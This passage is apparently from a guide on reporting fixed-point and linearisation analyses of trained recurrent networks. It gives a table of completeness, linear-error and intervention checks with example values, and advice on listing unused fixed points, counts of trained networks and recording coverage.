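| Completeness check | The number and source of the starting states, how the count of points grew, and the total score where that test applies | Starts spread from −3 to +3; scores of +1, −1 and +1, which add up to 1 |
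| Linear error | The error over one step and over a whole trial, compared with how far the state moved | From 0.1 to 1.2, the linear replacement takes 7.0 time units and the network takes 8.3 |
| Intervention | The prediction made beforehand, the size of the change, the control and the result | A constant input of 0.1 lowers the upward push needed to flip the bit from 1.29 to 0.89 |

The report should also list the fixed points that seem to have no use, as Sussillo and Barak did, because a later test may show what they do. If the analysis covers several networks, the report should state how many were trained, how many were left out and why. If the network was fitted to recordings, the report should also state what fraction of the original units was recorded, whether the inputs were known or inferred, and whether anyone has tested the proposed mechanism in the original system.
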